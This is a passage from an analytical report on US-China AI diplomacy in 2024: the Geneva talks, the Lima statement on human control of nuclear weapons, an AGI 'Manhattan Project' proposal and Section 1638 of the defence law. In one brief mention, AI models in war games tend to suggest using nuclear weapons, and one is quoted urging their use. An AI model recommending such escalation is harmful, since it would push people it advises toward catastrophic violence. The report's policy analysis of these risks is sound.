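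That account is a little too simple. China also sent its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator, and Chhabra and Center were policy officials, whatever their expertise. MacCarthy and Schonander also say the meeting focused on military AI, which is hard to reconcile with the agenda officials described or with the absence of both defence ministries from the published lists. Singer's other description, that the two sides "expected to have different conversations", fits the evidence better. More engineers on the Chinese side might not have helped if the delegation's instructions were to talk about chips. These accounts are also American and mostly date from 2026, when the speakers were arguing about how Washington should handle the next round.

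### A complaint from each side

On 15 May, each government told its public that it had complained at the meeting, Washington about the misuse of AI and Beijing about American "restrictions and pressure".

Adrienne Watson, who issued the American statement, did not say what misuse she meant. Geopolitechs guessed at surveillance, disinformation and human rights, the usual American complaints, and thought the administration needed to mention them for its domestic audience with an election coming. That seems plausible, since the White House could then show that it had raised objections during seven hours of talks with Beijing. But a complaint showed only that the administration had been firm, not that the talks had succeeded, and China had made one too. The White House statement claimed only one benefit from the meeting itself, that keeping lines of communication open was part of "responsibly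 managing competition", which was a reasonable aim but hard to campaign on.

Reporters focused on the two complaints. Keaten and Chan (2024) put both in the opening sentence of their Associated Press report, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, and wrote that the summaries "hinted at the tension" between the two capitals. They mentioned the agreement that AI "poses risks" much further down. This was the main point the two accounts shared, but both countries had already signed a declaration on AI risks at the British summit the previous November, as Han had noted, so Americans were unlikely to find it remarkable.

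The Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) presented the same events as a story of a reasonable China and an obstructive America. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party, and this article ran in its English edition, which is meant partly for foreigners. It reproduced most of the Foreign Ministry's readout but translated the Chinese complaint as one about "restrictions and suppression", a harsher phrase than the one the Associated Press had used. Li Haidong, a professor at the China Foreign Affairs University, told the paper that the United States tended to "weaponize AI" to keep its advantage. Lü Xiang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, took the officials' remarks before the meeting as proof that American hardliners would not change their attitude. Beijing's version thus used the statements that protected Biden from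 the charge of softness at home as evidence of American hostility. The article still called the dialogue a positive sign, and some of the experts it quoted hoped the talks would reduce misunderstandings.

### How American reporters and specialists saw it

Before the meeting, most coverage repeated the officials' low expectations. The day before the talks, Semafor published *US and China's AI talks likely won't result in any deals* (Capelouto, 2024). The article cited Breaking Defense's observation that the White House had been vague about what it would discuss and clearer about what was probably off the agenda, including AI in nuclear arsenals and in election interference. The Washington Times (2024) had reported the previous November that critics thought China could not be trusted with any AI deal, but its preview of the talks opened with the administration's description of them and no criticism.

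Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, was kinder. It counted AI among the three main results of Woodside and treated the coming session, along with the resumed military contacts and the fentanyl talks, as a sign of progress on all three. This was fair, since all three things Biden had promised in November were under way by May, and the administration could have made more of it. But the outlet also described the talks as "aimed at regulating" AI, which went well beyond anything officials had claimed.

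Specialists gave the meeting its warmest reception. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024) that it was "vitally important" for the two countries to start talking frankly about AI safety. The same Associated Press report cited American technology experts who thought the meeting could offer a glimpse of Beijing's thinking. Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University and a former board member of OpenAI, said the "real verdict" would be whether the talks continued, which could not be known on the day. Her remark is quoted in *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*.

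Members of Congress hardly appear in this coverage. Han, Capelouto, Radio Free Asia and the Associated Press stories before and after the meeting quote none of them on the subject. Keaten and Chan mention lawmakers once, only to say that some feared China might use AI-generated fakes to spread political disinformation. Members may have spoken about the meeting in hearings, letters or press releases that reporters ignored, but the coverage suggests that neither attacks on Biden over it nor celebration by his party were prominent enough to make the news.

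### The fear for export controls

The charge most likely to hurt the administration was that it would trade away export controls for Chinese promises about safety. Jude Blanchette had raised a subtler version with Raja Krishnamoorthi before the Woodside summit, asking whether officials might hold back a new restriction just to keep a dialogue going.

Beijing gave people good reason to worry that the talks would lead to looser technology controls. Its delegation wanted the controls loosened, and attendees said it raised them early. The Los Angeles Times recalled China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's talks with Beijing on cybersecurity, both of which ended in agreements that Washington now thinks put American companies at a disadvantage. On the press call, an official said that technology protection was not negotiable but that Washington was open to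 starting a channel to discuss such issues, which might have alarmed a suspicious listener.

The administration does not seem to have given anything away, however. Singer writes that in 2024 the United States rejected a "chips for safety" bargain, which would have loosened chip controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures. Officials had not obviously softened their plans to protect the atmosphere in Geneva either. BusinessLIVE's *US China to discuss AI risks* (2024), a Reuters report published on the eve of the talks, mentioned the agency's earlier story about planned guardrails on American AI models, which would have extended the controls from chips to the most advanced models. The guardrails were only a reported plan, and nobody outside the government could know whether officials were holding back some other measure. Still, an administration that wanted to please Beijing would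 hardly have let such a plan become known that month.

The Chinese had the opposite fear, that Washington would use safety as one more excuse for holding China back, and that fear has lasted. Before the talks that Trump and Xi agreed on in 2026, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that they could become another attempt at containment, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). The remedy for both fears is to keep chips out of the safety talks. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend this, and they cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants much tighter chip controls and says that tightening them would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". On this view, a hawk on chips has no reason to oppose talks about safety. But in Geneva only Washington wanted to keep the two subjects apart, and talks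 that excluded chips may not have been worth much to Beijing.

### Why no second round followed

At first a second session seemed likely. Geopolitechs expected one because both governments' readouts had stressed continuity. According to China-US Focus, Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's cyber ambassador, said in Washington on 6 June that the United States wanted to continue the talks, and suggested that the two governments could exchange views on how to align advanced AI with human values.

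It's not clear why the two sides never met again that year. Center's interview explains why the first meeting disappointed the Americans but not why it had no successor. The Chinese had learned that neither chips nor joint research was available, so they had less reason to return. Beijing had also declined to schedule a follow-up to a November 2023 meeting on arms control, US officials said in the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*. Chinese reluctance is therefore a reasonable guess at why the AI talks stopped. Time was also short, because the American election was six months away and Beijing didn't know who would be president next.

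The two governments were still talking in general. In Beijing at the end of August, Sullivan called open lines of communication "critical" and said the two sides had begun planning a call between their leaders, according to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024). Biden and Xi issued the Lima statement in November, though no second AI session had taken place.

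Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he urged the incoming Trump team to "pick up that dialogue", but that they "didn't seem particularly interested" because their approach to AI was far more laissez-faire. A week after the Geneva meeting, Manoj Harjani, an analyst in Singapore, had warned in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that a Trump administration might suspend the talks altogether. The talks were easy for a new president to ignore because they rested on a promise between Biden and Xi and had produced no result that anyone in Washington was eager to defend.

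### Was it worth holding?

Two years later, Singer judged that the meeting had "failed to deliver meaningful progress". *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, one of the US government's nuclear weapons laboratories, called the dialogue's outcomes "modest" and counted the Lima statement as the most significant advance. Whether Geneva deserves any credit for Lima is uncertain. The officials in Geneva had avoided committing themselves on nuclear weapons, and the statement came from the leaders six months later. The meeting failed Toner's test, at least for the two years in which no official talks on AI safety took place.

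Some observers thought the meeting was valuable in itself. Harjani thought it set a precedent at a tense time, even though both governments had kept expectations low. Geopolitechs called it "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but still a success, since the two leading AI powers had managed to discuss the subject calmly. Some former American officials go further and defend such talks on national security grounds. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who said that talking is how Americans "get visibility into where China is going". She was speaking of the 2026 talks, but the argument also applies to Geneva. Chhabra and Center learned there that the Chinese government, or at least its delegation, cared more about chips than about losing control of AI. That was useful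 to know, but the administration could hardly present it to voters as an achievement.

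## How was the Lima statement on nuclear weapons received?

American reporters gave the Lima statement more prominence than the AI part of the Woodside summit, and covered it more favourably than the Geneva meeting. Several news organisations put it in their headlines, and one called it a "big victory" for Biden. But Donald Trump had won the presidential election eleven days earlier, and most reports soon turned to him. The Select Committee seems to have taken no notice of the statement. Three days after Lima, a commission that advises Congress made news by proposing a crash programme to build the most advanced AI systems before China.

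### What China had declined to say

The statement was news mainly because Washington had publicly asked China to make one and China had not done so. On 2 May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva meeting, Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the State Department, took questions online from journalists in Asia and Australia. According to the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), a Japanese reporter asked first whether he saw any chance of controlling AI in nuclear command and control. Dean talked instead about the Political Declaration on military AI, which 54 countries had endorsed by then, and about the nuclear treaty that Russia had stopped observing.

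Dean's appeal to China came in reply to a later question from Colin Clark of Breaking Defense, who asked about keeping a human in charge of decisions when cyber attacks move so fast. Dean said he wasn't sure whether Clark had nuclear weapons in mind, but that the United States would "never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI". He added that it "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation". The Japan Times (2024) reported that he had urged the two countries to match the American declaration, which is a little stronger than what he said.

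Dean also asked for less than the United States had promised in 2022, because he mentioned only the decision itself. China could therefore meet his request with a single sentence, and the one it accepted in Lima is very close to what he described.

Less than three weeks after the briefing, Manoj Harjani suggested in his RSIS commentary that future AI talks should prioritize this subject. He cited an estimate that China had about 500 nuclear warheads, up from 350 in 2021. The United States had 3,708, but he was worried about how fast the Chinese stockpile was growing.

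Over the following months, Beijing gave no sign that it was about to agree. In July it broke off arms control consultations with Washington, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, and in late September it fired an intercontinental missile into the South Pacific, its first such test in 44 years (Gupta, *US-China Relations*, 2024). Tarun Chhabra, who had led the American delegation in Geneva, said that summer that all countries should "sign up" to keeping autonomous systems away from nuclear launch decisions (GZERO Media, *China’s nuclear noncommitment*, 2024). The article also reports that the White House had disclosed China's refusal to make the commitment. Experts told GZERO that China had signalled at the United Nations that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided saying so directly about nuclear weapons.

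On 9 and 10 September, officials from nearly 100 countries met in Seoul for the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Sixty-one countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action", while thirty, including China, did not, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*. Russia was excluded because of its invasion of Ukraine.

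China had endorsed the document from the first summit, held in The Hague in 2023. But Lee's Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, described that document as a "modest" call to action, and officials in Seoul thought the new text was more practical. The new text includes a promise by governments to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. This is close to the American wording of 2022 and much broader than what China accepted two months later. Beijing may have been willing all along to accept a promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not one that also covered related actions. If so, it did not change its mind between September and November. That is only a guess, since the blueprint covered military AI in general and China may have disliked some other part of it.

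The American business magazine Fortune ran AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The headline mentioned only the nuclear passage of the Seoul blueprint and made a non-binding text sound like a ban. Anyone who remembered it would have been surprised by the news from Lima. A reporter there asked Jake Sullivan how Beijing had moved from refusing to sign "the deal that came out of Seoul" to agreeing with Biden. Sullivan said he couldn't speak to China's decision-making.

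### The headlines

According to the White House transcript, Sullivan told reporters that this was "the first time the U.S. and the PRC has made this statement", a line most of them used. He said it mattered because of the long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field.

Reuters's four-sentence report, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2024), quoted the two White House sentences on nuclear weapons and military AI and added that this "would mark the first time" the countries had made such a declaration. Bloomberg's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* opened by describing the agreement as a mutual promise that neither nation would turn over control of its nuclear weapons to AI programs. Both agencies attributed the agreement to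 the White House, although the Chinese readout contained almost the same sentence.

National Public Radio (NPR) used a more cautious headline. In the version on a Minnesota station's website, MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step* (2024), it describes the two leaders as taking a first step "to limit AI and nuclear decisions". NPR also described what was new more precisely than Sullivan had, reporting that this was the first time China had made the statement. The United States had been making it since 2022.

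These headlines are not false, but they make the statement sound bigger than it was. Reporters took the mention of AI from the sentence's context and from Sullivan's explanation. "Won't give AI control over nuclear weapons" could suggest that the two countries would keep AI out of their nuclear forces, but they had promised only that a human would make the final decision. A year earlier, a false report of a ban on AI weapons had made Biden's modest result at Woodside look like a failure, whereas nobody had predicted a ban in Lima.

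GZERO, a news site about world politics, was the most enthusiastic. In *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, Nover (2024) wrote that Biden "walked away with a big victory" from what was probably his last meeting with Xi, because China had reportedly resisted any engagement in nuclear arms talks for months. He also mentioned an October national security memorandum in which the Biden administration had barred using AI to bypass existing nuclear launch procedures. In terms of concessions, he had a point, since China had agreed to something it had avoided saying and Biden had accepted no new limits in return.

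Most editors covering Woodside put fentanyl and military contacts ahead of AI, or left AI out of their headlines. The Lima statement got more attention partly because "humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons" is easier to understand than the purpose of a dialogue. It also had less competition, because the leaders spent much of their ninety minutes looking back over four years and Biden mostly wanted to protect earlier gains on drugs and climate. The nuclear sentence was the main new item in the readouts.

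Digital Watch's *Biden and Xi reach agreement to restrict AI in nuclear weapons decisions* cited Reuters as saying it was uncertain whether the Lima statement would lead to more talks or to any concrete action.

### A president with nine weeks left

Biden was by then a lame duck, still in office after the election of his successor. The Diplomat (2024), a magazine about Asia and the Pacific, called the nuclear commitment the "biggest news" of the meeting but doubted that it would last, because "initiatives launched under a lame duck president have little value". It described the meeting as positioning for the change of government, with Biden defending his China strategy and Xi trying to set terms for Trump.

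The Diplomat supported its doubts with Trump's first term, when the two governments made ambitious plans for four regular dialogues and all four fell apart within a year. It also noted that Beijing had sanctioned Marco Rubio, Trump's choice for secretary of state, in 2020, which barred him from travelling to China. These are good reasons to doubt that the talks begun in Geneva would continue, but weaker reasons to dismiss the Lima statement. Officials don't have to meet to uphold a principle, and this one already matched American policy, so Trump could keep it without doing anything. But he had no reason to mention it, and after 20 January the people who had negotiated it would be out of office.

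According to the White House transcript, reporters in Lima asked Sullivan about the nuclear statement four times, more than about any other result of the meeting. They brought up Trump or his coming administration at least six times, asking about tariffs, a possible trip to Beijing in 2026 and whether Biden had carried messages between Trump and Xi.

The written reports had the same balance. NPR gave the nuclear statement the headline and the first two paragraphs, then moved on to the transition, Xi's complaints about export controls, Trump's cabinet and his promised tariffs. The German broadcaster DW opened by noting that this was the last such meeting and that Trump had threatened tariffs, and put the nuclear agreement under a subheading further down. The statement still made the news, but Trump's election gave reporters a larger story about the same meeting and removed the usual follow-up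 question of what Biden would do next.

Sullivan made a stronger promise about export controls on advanced chips than about the nuclear statement. He said the administration would keep urging the next team to retain the controls, while of the statement he said that "we hope" it "can be carried forward". The controls were backed by a bureaucracy, and The Diplomat expected them to survive because they dated from Trump's first term.

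American advocates of AI regulation were pleased but worried. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024), published on 21 November, says the agreement is "at face value" a great achievement. To show why it matters, the paper notes that AI models have tended to suggest nuclear weapons in war games, and that one wrote, "We have it! Let's use it". It also warns that the statement was not binding, a formal agreement might not follow, and Trump's approach to foreign policy was unpredictable.

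In December, Gupta counted the nuclear affirmation among the gains of the past eighteen months, along with restored military contacts, more flights and the return of pandas. He thought the two presidents had been picking "low-hanging fruit". His subtitle, though, was "Trump's Return Scrambles Outlook". He described the affirmation as covering AI in the command and control of critical weapons generally, "especially" nuclear ones, which is broader than anything in the readouts.

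### Silence on the Select Committee

The Select Committee was the part of Congress with the most obvious reason to comment, and its two leaders made statements before the meeting. Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, defended "open lines of communication, even with our foreign adversaries" in his statement of 13 November (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Krishnamoorthi Statement on Upcoming Biden-Xi Meeting*, 2024), much as he had a year earlier. He said it was essential not to lose them during the change of presidents. He wanted Biden to be firm about Chinese cyberattacks, the treatment of the Uyghurs and instability in the Indo-Pacific, but he did not mention AI or nuclear weapons.

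John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who had given Biden some credit for the fentanyl deal in 2023, now chaired the House Select Committee on the CCP. He published his statement the next day, and the committee's weekly newsletter, *The Select* (2024), reprinted it. Moolenaar told Biden to stand up to Beijing's military aggression, call out its role in the fentanyl trade, warn it against attacks on American infrastructure and make clear that American money would no longer pay for China's military build-up or "technological ambitions". He hoped Biden would deliver "the message that America is strong". He did not mention AI either, and unlike Krishnamoorthi he said nothing in favour of talking.

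On the same Thursday, two days before the Lima meeting, Moolenaar introduced a bill to revoke China's permanent normal trade relations, the status that has given Chinese goods ordinary American tariff rates since 2000. Rubio, Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley had already introduced a companion bill in the Senate. Republicans on the committee had long asked for this kind of step because Congress could take it alone, without having to trust anything Xi said.

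Neither man could have commented on the statement on 13 or 14 November, because it had not yet been announced. But Dean's appeal and China's refusal in Seoul were both public, so either man could have asked Biden to press for the nuclear pledge. Krishnamoorthi had a particular opportunity to do so, because human control of nuclear weapons is a good example of what open communication with an adversary might achieve. The subject was apparently not on his list of issues for Biden to raise.

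The Washington Times (2024) published an interview with Moolenaar on 17 November, the day after the Lima meeting. He did not mention the statement, though he may have given the interview before the leaders met. His priorities for the next Congress were restrictions on Chinese biotechnology companies, limits on American investment in China and an end to the duty-free treatment of cheap parcels. He was "very optimistic", partly because Trump had picked Rubio, Michael Waltz and Elise Stefanik, all known for being tough on Beijing, for senior posts.

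The House Select Committee on the CCP sent out its next newsletter on 25 November. Its six items on the committee's week include a simulated war over Taiwan, Moolenaar's television interview about trade status, a joint letter with Krishnamoorthi about a Chinese camera maker, and the sentencing of 45 Hong Kong activists. None is about the Lima statement. Since the newsletter covers the committee's own activities, the omission suggests that the Republican majority issued no statement or letter about Lima worth repeating. Individual members may still have commented. Krishnamoorthi sometimes praised the Biden administration on his own, according to The Washington Times, and a Republican newsletter would probably not have reported it if he had welcomed the agreement without Moolenaar.

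The silence is therefore well established only for the Select Committee, and mainly for its Republicans. The reports by Reuters, NPR, GZERO and The Diplomat quote no member of Congress or of Trump's team on the statement. A search for a reaction from Edward Markey, the Democratic senator who had argued in 2023 that only a law would bind later presidents, found nothing, but that is weak evidence. Members of the Senate committees on foreign relations and armed services, or Representative Ted Lieu, may have commented in places these reports did not cover. The evidence does not justify concluding that Congress as a whole ignored Lima, especially since it wrote a version of the same principle into the defence law only weeks later.

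Even so, the response differed from the one to Woodside in 2023, when Republicans attacked the summit loudly without mentioning the AI talks. In 2024 Moolenaar had a more specific result to criticize, from a meeting he had publicly warned Biden about, but he spent the following week talking about trade. The statement may have offered little to attack, since Biden had made no concession and few Republicans would argue that a machine should launch nuclear missiles. Republicans may also have thought Biden was no longer worth attacking. Both explanations are probably true, and the evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

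### The commission's "Manhattan Project"

On 19 November, three days after the Lima meeting, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created this advisory body in 2000 to study how trade and economic ties with China affect American security. Its twelve members, who come from both parties, approved the report unanimously and made 32 recommendations. The first is that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort to build the first atomic bomb during the Second World War.

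The commission used AGI to mean AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. To reach it, the commission wanted Congress to authorise and fund multiyear government contracts with leading AI, cloud computing and data centre companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give the supplies those companies need a "DX rating", which means orders for them are filled first.

The commission's text was current only to 11 October, five weeks before the two leaders met in Lima, so the recommendation was not a response to their statement. It does not contradict the statement either, since a government could race to build powerful AI and still insist that a person decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But the commission did criticise China's conduct in the diplomacy that had led to Lima. It wrote that China had used "the promise of bilateral dialogues on narrow areas of common interest"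 to try to derail American competition with it. It also found that China had kept trying to weaken American policies "without changing its own behavior", despite the agreement of late 2023 to cooperate on AI, climate and other subjects.

Jude Blanchette had raised this worry with Krishnamoorthi in 2023, and now commissioners from both parties unanimously backed it. It deserves more weight than the Republican attacks on Woodside because Democrats agreed to it. But the commission was describing what China had tried to do, and did not claim that Washington had held anything back as a result.

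The commission's leaders had a chance to update their findings at the launch, but neither mentioned the Lima statement. Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, spoke about the economy and technology. She named AI as one of the fields in which China was speeding up its efforts, but did not mention her own commission's AGI programme. Price (2024), in *Opening Statement of Reva Price, Vice Chair*, covered security. She cited China's missile test in the Pacific and said that Beijing "professes interest in de-escalation" with the United States while refusing to take responsibility for its own actions. The Lima statement could have served as an example of this or an exception to it.

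News organisations led with different proposals from the commission. For Reuters, Martina and Tong (2024) opened *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* with the AGI proposal, but noted that the commission had offered no specific investment strategy. For the Associated Press, Tang (2024) opened *Congressional panel urges toughing the US-China trade relationship* with the call to end China's normal trade status, which the commission had made for the first time and which echoed the bills by Moolenaar and Rubio. Fox News (2024) also opened with trade. The AGI proposal therefore probably reached fewer general readers that day than the Lima statement had three days earlier, when major news agencies put the nuclear pledge in their headlines.

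The AGI proposal received attention for longer, however. The trade magazine InformationWeek covered it two days later in *The New Cold War* (Snider, 2024), and the technology site eWeek was still introducing it to readers on 13 December in *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* (Rinko, 2024). People in Washington also argued for it explicitly. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former Senate aide, told a hearing on the report that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage". Support for the Lima statement came from Sullivan, who was leaving office, and some advocates who doubted it would last.

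Kuiken's remark appeared in The Washington Times (2024) on 26 November, in an article that also discussed the dangers of AI at length. It quoted the head of an AI security centre at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee laboratory that grew out of the original Manhattan Project, on the harm a misaligned system could do. It also described a warning from Henry Kissinger's last book and a naval officer's vision of crews steering and arming a battleship using brain technology. The article did not mention the agreement on human control of nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi had reached ten days earlier.

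## Why did Congress put the same principle into law?

On 23 December 2024, a little over five weeks after the Lima statement, Biden signed the defence law that contains Section 1638. The section declares that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's order to use nuclear weapons. The idea predates the agreement between Biden and Xi, although Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* described the provision in December as a policy the two leaders had settled in Lima. The lawmakers behind it had been working on it since 2023, mainly because they wanted to bind American presidents, and the House passed an earlier version in June 2024, when China was still declining to make any such promise. The final rule was weaker than the one they had first proposed.

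### The bill of April 2023

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Ted Lieu of California, both Democrats, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2023. The bill would have used Congress's power over spending to prohibit federal funding for a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without "meaningful human control". Officials cannot legally spend public money on something Congress has forbidden, so the ban would have bound them in a way that a declaration of principle does not. The president would still have been free to order a launch himself.

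Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, names two other members behind the effort, Virginia Democrat Don Beyer and Colorado Republican Ken Buck. The Washington Times reported that four Republican representatives supported the bill by the time of the Woodside summit, and it mentioned no Republican senators. Those four were a small share of the more than 200 Republicans then in the House, but they were more Republican support than the AI talks with China are on record as having received in Congress.

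Lieu also tried that year to attach the principle to the annual defence bill. Kasperowicz reported for Fox News, in *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand ‘human control’ in defense policy bill*, that the amendment had support from both parties, and he took this as a sign that lawmakers were increasingly worried about AI acting on its own decisions. He also reported that senior military leaders said they were already following the rule. The most obvious objection is therefore that the amendment was unnecessary, although a supporter could answer that putting the rule into law would place no new burden on the military.

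Neither the bill nor the amendment became law. When Section 1638 took effect in December 2024, the advocacy group Encode said that until then there had been "zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems".

### Markey's answer to the Woodside summit

While Biden was meeting Xi on 15 November 2023, Markey and Lieu were on Capitol Hill with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, showing a short film about a US–China war set off by faulty AI systems. Markey told the audience that the country needed new laws whether or not the two presidents reached an agreement on autonomous weapons. He argued that nothing Xi said to Biden that day was "binding on the next two presidents, which is why you need laws". A law, he said, would make sure that the successors of "those people who just gave their word" kept to the policy.

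He was right that a statute is harder to remove than a political commitment. To repeal a statute, both chambers must pass a bill and the president must sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto.

But Markey's bill would have stopped only a future American president, not a future Chinese leader, from automating a launch, and the film he had just shown was about a war between the two countries. Only an agreement with Beijing could address the Chinese side of that danger, and neither government had announced one on nuclear weapons at Woodside. Markey did not attack Biden for talking to Xi, and his argument is compatible with pursuing both a law and an agreement. Still, he was a leading advocate in Congress for keeping AI away from nuclear launches, and he reacted to the summit by telling people not to rely on it.

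### Section 1638, draft by draft

The provision that did pass began in the House. Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, had released his text of the defence bill by 14 May 2024, the day of the Geneva meeting, and the committee planned to debate and amend it on 22 May, according to Forza DC's *64th NDAA House Mark* (2024). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2024), dated 5 June, covers the bill that emerged from the committee. It lists among the nuclear measures a declaration that it was US policy to keep a "human in the loop" for critical decisions on nuclear weapons.

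| Date | Step | Distance from the Lima statement |
|---|---|---|
| By 5 June 2024 | House committee approves a bill with the "human in the loop" policy | 23 weeks before |
| 14 June | House passes the bill | 22 weeks before |
| 8 July | Senate committee reports its own bill, with no such provision | 19 weeks before |
| October | Senate leaders file a package of changes to their bill | About a month before |
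| 16 November | Biden and Xi issue the Lima statement | |
| 7 December | Negotiators publish a joint text with new wording | 3 weeks after |
| 11 December | House passes it, 281–140 | Over 3 weeks after |
| 18 December | Senate passes it, 85–14 | Over 4 weeks after |
| 23 December | Biden signs it | Over 5 weeks after |

The dates of the House and Senate drafts come from Bill Sponsor's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* (2024), the Congressional Research Service (2025) and Mondaq's *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill*. Liang's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion* (2025) reports the final votes and the signature.

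The Lima statement therefore can't have inspired the House provision. Liang writes that the House wanted Congress to mirror language the Biden administration had been using since 2022. The House committee, which had a Republican majority, put Biden's nuclear policy into its bill in nearly his own words, while the Senate committee, led by the Democrat Jack Reed, proposed nothing on the subject.

The Lima statement could have affected only the last stage, when negotiators from the two chambers merged their bills. They had to decide whether to keep a House provision that the Senate bill lacked, and the news that China accepted the principle may have made it easier to keep. Nobody involved seems to have said so in public. The wording of Section 1638 doesn't suggest it either, because it doesn't include the phrase "human control", which both governments used in Lima.

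The negotiators adopted the House provision but made one important change, replacing "human in the loop" with "positive human actions". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Final Summary* (2024) shows the drafts side by side. Liang says the negotiators "significantly changed" what the House had recommended.

*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, reprinted by AGORA, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through the way the weapons work, the way messages from commanders are checked, or damage to "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

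A "positive" action most naturally means something a person has to do. A system that would fire unless somebody stopped it would not meet that standard, so the new phrase may be stricter than a loose reading of "human in the loop". But the House text was about critical decisions, whereas the final text is about carrying out a decision the president has already made. Congress evidently assumed that the president would decide, and it didn't address what information software might give him beforehand. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI in early-warning networks and in planning, as long as the military took "particular care" that the new tools did not make its most important weapons easier to compromise.

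### The lobbying

Encode, which had also worked on SB 1047, a California bill on the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, claims much of the credit. The group says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it "helped develop key aspects of the provision". It says it worked with the offices of both armed services committees and led a coalition that included former defence officials, former National Security Council staff, arms control experts and AI safety researchers. It names Markey, Lieu and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat in the House, as "congressional champions".

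The announcement is an advocacy group's account of its own success, and it leaves out who wrote which words and who asked for the change from the House text. It also overstates what was new. Section 1638 was the first law on human control, but the United States already had a policy on it from 2022. Markey and Lieu had done the most to put the idea in front of Congress, since their bill came first. The announcement gives no details of what Jacobs did.

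Encode did not mention Xi or Lima in its announcement. Neither did the Center for AI Policy when it welcomed the law in *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, although it had published a paper praising the Lima statement a month earlier. The center described Section 1638 as a directive to keep nuclear weapons under "meaningful human control", a phrase that was in Markey's failed bill but isn't in the law. It wanted the next defence bill to extend the rule to every strategic decision about escalating a conflict, because AI "should never decide whether to start a war".

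### What a policy statement can make a president do

Section 1638 doesn't order or ban anything. Its opening part, on the opportunities and risks of AI, is a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion that puts members' views on record. A president can ignore it without breaking the law.

The part about positive human actions is a "statement of policy", in which Congress declares the policy of the United States. This carries more weight than a statement of Congress's own opinion. Officials are supposed to take such statements into account when they write directives, and judges may consult them to interpret an unclear provision elsewhere in a law. But they don't normally create a duty that anyone can enforce in court. The best-known example is in the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, in which Congress declared that the United States would regard any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force as a matter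 of "grave concern". Presidents of both parties have treated that sentence as a guide while deciding for themselves what it requires.

Section 1638 is mild even for a statement of policy. It provides that AI "should not" compromise the safeguards, rather than "shall not". It sets no tasks or deadlines for officials, requires no report and withholds no money. Its value is mostly political. A president who wanted to automate the execution of launch orders would be contradicting a statutory policy his predecessor signed, and members of the defence committees could cite the text when questioning his generals at a hearing. The provision has no expiry date, so it remained law when Trump took office four weeks after Biden signed it.

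### Five versions of one principle

The Biden administration had issued its own rule two months before the law and three weeks before the Lima meeting. On 24 October 2024 it published a national security memorandum on AI and a framework that lists uses of AI forbidden to national security agencies. The framework forbids taking the human out of the loop in actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. This turned the 2022 commitment into an instruction to officials.

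| Text | What people must control | Legal force | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 commitment by France, the United Kingdom and the United States | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Political commitment to other countries | Any president, for the United States |
| 2023 bill | Nuclear launches by autonomous systems | A binding ban on spending, had it passed | Congress, had it passed |
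| October 2024 memorandum and framework | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision to begin or end nuclear use | Binding instruction to national security agencies | Any president |
| Lima statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment by two leaders | Either government |
| Section 1638 | The execution of the president's decision | Statute, but only a statement of policy | Congress |

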